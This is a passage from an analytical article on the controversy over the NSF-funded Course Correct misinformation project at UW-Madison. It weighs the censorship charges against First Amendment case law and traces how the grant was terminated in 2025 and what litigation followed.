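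The NSF was least convincing on the charge of concealment. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Emails Show How Biden Officials Considered Covering Up Censorship Activities*, a spokesperson said that the agency "did not at any point attempt to conceal or mislead" anyone about Track F. The spokesperson added that the media strategy went against official NSF policy, and that the agency's leaders had not known about it and were not using it. This amounts to an admission that staff had drawn up the strategy. The denial of concealment is also hard to reconcile with the talk of taking the project videos offline. Pozmantier, who ran the program, wanted to do this "ASAP" the day after the same news service had linked to them, though the agency's leaders may well have known nothing about that either.

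### The charge of intimidation

The project's defenders included Representatives Zoe Lofgren, Valerie Foushee and Haley Stevens, the Science Committee Democrats who had objected to the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction. In a statement that Foushee's office published on 7 February 2024, they said that the scientists the Judiciary Committee targeted, including students, had faced intimidation by the committee and "death threats by online mobs". They compared the investigation to earlier Republican attacks on climate scientists and urged the NSF to keep funding the research.

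Threats against students are serious whatever one thinks of the grants, but the statement does little to answer the House report. The three call the attack "baseless" without disputing any specific finding, and they do not mention Course Correct. They also warn about disinformation from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which has little to do with a project designed around what Americans were posting about vaccines and elections.

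Wagner said it felt as though the goal was to stop the research, and that the investigation had slowed the team down but had not changed its interests. The team had renamed the project Chime, he said, partly to make it harder to misrepresent wilfully. Alex Abdo, a lawyer at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, thought the investigation was so broad that it was chilling constitutionally protected research. A spokesperson for the Judiciary Committee replied that it wrote only to bodies with a connection to the federal government "in the context of moderating speech online", but Wagner denied that the project had such a connection. Turley did not believe that anyone had been silenced. He said he had no objection to academics studying disinformation, only to projects meant to "play an active role" in fighting it alongside government and companies. By that standard, Course Correct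 was a fair target, because the NSF was paying it to intervene.

### Charges without a public answer

Some of the criticism seems to have gone unanswered. In *Externalizing the Difficult Responsibility of Censorship* (2024), Turley complains that Wagner and Pozmantier suggested in their emails that one of his columns was wrong but "do not state a single mistaken fact". They had no obligation to list errors in private emails, but Wagner does not appear to have published a list afterwards either. The team has not publicly explained what it had paid Twitter for when it asked for a refund, or what became of the bots and influencers in the 2021 abstract. The NSF disowned the media strategy but did not say whether it was proper for a program manager to discuss hostile columnists with a researcher he was funding.

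The researchers never said publicly how they would keep the detection software from people who wanted to remove posts, and this is the most important omission in their answers. The FAQ's assurance about content moderation covers only what the Wisconsin team itself would do. In the 2021 abstract, the researchers also promised, for the sake of transparency, to make all of the underlying code and data available to other social and computer scientists. That would have let critics check how the system labelled claims, but it would also have made it easier for someone who wanted to remove posts to get the software.

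## Whether funded corrections can be censorship, and how the grant ended

Wagner and Jordan had different ideas of censorship, and American constitutional law is much closer to Wagner's. The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing speech, either directly or by pressuring a private company, but it lets the government speak for itself and pay others to speak.

### Coercion, persuasion and payment

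The Supreme Court decided two cases about indirect suppression of speech a few months after the House report came out. In NRA v. Vullo, the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, of pressing insurers to drop it after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. According to the complaint, Vullo told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped covering gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if it was true. An official may criticise a group harshly and urge others to shun it, but may not use state power to make them. But in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages.

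Murthy v. Missouri, decided a month after Vullo, was closer to the committee's theory. Two states and five social media users had sued over federal officials' contacts with platforms about posts on subjects such as COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that they had not tied particular officials' pressure to particular restrictions on their posts, and that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate. The majority did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues dissented, saying that at least one plaintiff had standing and that the officials had probably broken the law.

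Course Correct is very different from either case. UW-Madison is a public university, so the First Amendment binds it, but it has no regulatory power over Twitter, and the team dealt with the company as a customer. A plaintiff would also need to identify a restricted post and offer some evidence that the project caused the restriction, but committee staff produced neither.

In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Supreme Court largely answered the separate question of whether the government can pay for corrections. It allowed the government to fund family planning services while forbidding clinics to use the money for abortion counselling, reasoning that funding one activity does not suppress the alternative. By the same logic, a federally funded ad about *Listeria* in raw milk does not violate the rights of a farmer who says the milk is safe. The Court limited this principle in Rosenberger v. University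 of Virginia (1995), holding that a public university that subsidised a wide range of student publications could not refuse one because of its religious viewpoint. Track F was different because the NSF had not set it up to subsidise all opinions on a subject.

### State money in a live dispute

Critics can accept all of this and still make their best argument, which is that the state can distort a debate by paying to spread one side's message, even if it leaves every post online. If 300,000 people have seen the farmer's claim, the team can pay to show them all a reply, but the farmer has no federal grant to pay for a response. When the facts are in real dispute, public money would help determine which side people hear more often.

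Health departments routinely buy ads against smoking and for vaccination, and few people call them censors. Course Correct is more uncomfortable for two reasons. First, a health department usually puts its name on its ads, so voters know whom to blame for a bad one. The NSF funded Course Correct through a university, and it is unclear from the project's published descriptions whether the ads would name the funder. Second, the team planned to choose its audience by what people had been reading. Someone who learned that a federal grant had paid to find and correct them might reasonably dislike it, even if the correction was true.

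Choosing uncontroversial topics is not a lasting solution. The team had treated raw milk as non-partisan. In October 2024 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose tweet Jordan had used as an example of censorship, accused the Food and Drug Administration of suppressing raw milk. Kennedy became health secretary in February 2025. He also opposed adding fluoride to drinking water and had long questioned the safety of vaccines. A member of the cabinet now disagreed with most of the scientists who study these subjects on three of the team's pilot topics.

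This helps the critics in one way, because a government that can fund corrections of Kennedy's claims can also fund "corrections" that repeat them. But it also shows a weakness in their argument, because if a current political dispute is enough to rule out public funding, a politician can block funding for corrections about any fact by disputing it. The distortion argument is a good reason to keep election claims out of a project like this, name the funder on every ad and publish every correction. It could also justify not funding the work at all, as Massie preferred, but it doesn't make the ads censorship.

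### The software in other hands

The detection software is a more serious worry because it maps the accounts spreading a false claim. A moderator could turn that map into a removal list by adding only the addresses of the posts and a platform rule that they broke.

The advertising step might also have given a platform a list of people who had probably seen a false claim. Some advertising systems let a customer upload a list of accounts to reach, but the platform would have received such a list only if the Wisconsin team had used that feature. Uploading it would not amount to asking the platform to remove anyone.

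MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media watchdog, described Track F in *Initiative #5* (2025) as an effort to build "weapons of mass deletion" and claimed that its purpose was to "actively target and delete speech". It gave Meedan as its example. The description is wrong for Course Correct, and the watchdog offered no instance of the Wisconsin team deleting anything or asking a platform to.

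A survey of the field suggests otherwise. In April 2025, a journalist who had worked in trust and safety, the part of a technology company that handles abuse, contacted the lead researchers on 136 NSF grants for Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research*. None of the studies the journalist reviewed appeared to work directly with a platform to remove content. The article does not name Course Correct, however, and the NSF had funded at least one tool for moderators, Michigan's WiseDex. The journalist added that removal would have been lawful anyway, because platforms have a First Amendment right to curate what they publish. That right covers a platform's own decisions, but it does not settle whether a public body may pressure the platform into them, which was the issue in Vullo.

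Neither side has cited a public record of Course Correct flagging a post to a platform. Doing so would not necessarily have been illegal, since Vullo allows officials to persuade, but it would have contradicted Wagner's defence. Without such a record, the risk of misuse is a good reason to control who gets the software, but it is weak evidence that the team had censored anyone.

### The subpoenas

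The project's defenders thought the committee, not the project, was burdening speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) made a careful version of this argument about an earlier subpoena to the Stanford Internet Observatory. FIRE's opposition is awkward for the committee because its head, Greg Lukianoff, testified at the February 2024 hearing, and the group has called government attempts to label speech as misinformation "a free-speech nightmare".

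The Stanford subpoena demanded all the observatory's communications with any company about "the accuracy or truth of content". FIRE's *Statement on congressional letters and subpoenas to researchers studying ‘misinformation’* objected that this would force scholars to hand over their research, because much of their work was studying false rumours. FIRE relied on Sweezy v. New Hampshire (1957), in which the Supreme Court sided with a Marxist economist who had refused to answer a state attorney general's questions about a university lecture. One opinion in the case allows political interference in scholarship only for reasons that are "exigent and obviously compelling". FIRE accepted that Congress may sometimes demand information, but urged the committee to withdraw the subpoena and find another way to investigate.

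The committee responds that Congress is entitled to know what federal money buys. Courts generally let Congress investigate subjects on which it could pass laws. NSF grants are such a subject, and Massie had a bill about them ready.

The strength of each argument depends on the kind of document. The NSF's emails with a researcher it was funding are an obvious subject for oversight, as are any requests from that researcher to a platform. Drafts, unpublished data and scholars' private arguments about whether a claim is true deserve much more protection. The Wisconsin subpoena was about content moderation, so FIRE's objection applies to it less strongly than to the demand on Stanford. Even so, the investigation slowed the work, by Wagner's account.

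### From the executive order to the termination

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". It forbids federal officials to take part in or assist conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge an American's speech, and the use of taxpayers' money for such conduct. It also directs the attorney general to investigate government activities of this kind over the previous four years.

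Outside groups also looked for evidence. On 29 January Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal organisation, sent public records requests to Wisconsin and four other public universities. It wanted their communications with federal officials, social media companies and funders, including messages containing "red flags" such as "cancel" and "throttle", according to its *ADF presses five major universities for records on government censorship* (2025). The only tool it described was WiseDex. A month later it asked the NSF for messages between its staff and employees of companies such as Meta, Google and Reddit that contained terms like "election integrity" and "lab leak", according to *ADF digs into federal government’s censorship of Americans’ speech* (2025). These searches were sensible because a request to take down a post would probably have left an email.

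The project still had its grant at the start of April. The Federalist's *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025) quotes a UW-Madison spokesman saying that Course Correct had become Chime In "more than a year ago". By his account, the name changed well before Trump's election. Another spokesman confirmed that the NSF was still funding the project and described its subject as "important public health issues".

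The NSF published new priorities on Friday 18 April and began terminating awards the same day. *Updates on Priorities* (2025) lists misinformation research, diversity programs and environmental justice among the types of work the agency was ending. The NSF cited the January order, but its policy is broader. The order concerns conduct that *would* unconstitutionally abridge speech, and it is hard to see how an ad about raw milk would do that. The NSF refused to support research on combating misinformation that "could be used to infringe" on protected speech in a way that advances "a preferred narrative" on matters of public debate. The words "could be used" cover almost any detection software, whoever is using it, and the clause about "a preferred narrative" makes the critics' argument about distortion a funding rule.

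Wagner lost the grant that day. A week later, PBS Wisconsin's presenter read out a shortened version of this policy as the reason. Wagner told the program that after so long under scrutiny "we knew this day was coming". Daily Caller News Foundation's *‘Misinformation’ Researchers Are Losing It After Trump Admin Cuts More Funding* quotes a post in which he called the terminations a "Friday Night Massacre of accurate information". The House report may have drawn the NSF's attention to the project, but the agency could easily have found it anyway. By Indicator's count, the NSF ended at least 25 misinformation grants that month, and Wagner's had "Misinformation" in its title.

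The NSF gave conflicting accounts of how it chose which awards to end. In a letter to UW-Madison about a different grant, it said it had "carefully and individually reviewed" each award. *Declaration of Judith Simcox* (Simcox, 2025) includes that letter as an exhibit. Brian Stone, the acting director, told a federal court that the agency had formed a panel to review awards and had identified them through keyword searches and analytics. Judge John Cronan, who quoted Stone in *Opinion and Order* (2025), noted that the termination letters before the court were nearly identical except for the award number. Keyword searches make mistakes, and Indicator found one terminated grant that mentioned misinformation in its abstract but was for teaching materials about artificial intelligence. Combating misinformation was Course Correct's purpose, however, so a careful reviewer applying the new policy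 would probably have ended its grant too.

The NSF never accused the team of censoring anyone. It said it was not alleging any deficiency in the terminated awards, such as misconduct or a breach of their terms, and that researchers therefore had no grounds for an appeal. The Republican congressman Tom Tiffany had suggested on the same PBS program that people upset by the cuts could make a case for restoring their money, but the agency was not considering appeals, so Wagner had no way to contest the termination with it.

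### The award and the unspent money

The terminated award was almost certainly number 2230692, the Phase 2 agreement. Wagner's team had only one award worth $5 million, and the first phase had ended long before. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul Sues to Block National Science Foundation Funding and Program Cuts* (2025) also mentions the loss of projects "related to guidance against misinformation", wording similar to the award's official title.

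Published totals give only a rough idea of how much of the grant was left. According to the state's figures, UW-Madison had yet to draw about 42% of the value of 16 terminated NSF awards. In Indicator's national sample, about 31% of the money was at risk. At those rates, Course Correct would have lost between $1.5 million and $2.1 million. The loss may well be lower, because the project was in its third year and the University of Minnesota lists its share of the work as finished in August 2024.

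### The lawsuits

Wisconsin and 15 other states sued the NSF on 28 May 2025 in New York v. National Science Foundation. They asked the court to restore terminated grants and block the new priorities, but their case was mainly about programs to bring women, minorities and disabled people into science. Wagner's name is not on UW–Madison's (2025) list of the declarations its staff gave in this and other cases.

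Cronan refused a preliminary injunction on 1 August, mostly because the states had probably sued in the wrong court. A claim for more than $10,000 from the federal government generally belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, and he considered the demand to restore grants essentially a claim for money. The states dropped the case later that month without giving a reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. National Science Foundation*. Cronan therefore never ruled on whether the NSF could lawfully end a grant for combating misinformation. In September, a judge in Washington denied a similar request from academic groups over about 1,600 grant terminations, again partly because of doubts about jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Academic Groups Denied Early Relief Over Science Agency Grants* (2025).

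In June 2025, a federal judge in California ordered the NSF to reinstate awards that it had ended by form letter, and the agency restored 114 of them. The order covered only awards with a University of California researcher in a leading role, and none of Course Correct's named investigators worked there.

A First Amendment challenge to the termination would have been awkward for the project's defenders, because the principle in Rust that they need to show the government may fund corrections also gives it wide freedom to stop. The challenge would not have been hopeless, since the California judge thought the government had probably discriminated by viewpoint when it ended diversity grants. But the stronger complaint is about procedure, because the NSF cut off the project midway, under a policy introduced after the award, and allowed no appeal.

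### The project in 2026

There is no public sign that the grant has been reinstated. UW–Madison's *Federal research funding updates* reported in February 2026 that agencies had terminated or halted 145 of the university's awards and that lawsuits had restored 43, but it did not name them. The NSF's own list of terminations is little help because the agency had not updated it since June 2025, according to *New NSF terminations* (2026) by Grant Witness, a project that tracks the cuts. Wagner is still a professor at Madison, and in October PBS Wisconsin's *'Here & Now' Highlights* (2026) featured Wagner discussing deepfake videos in election messages.
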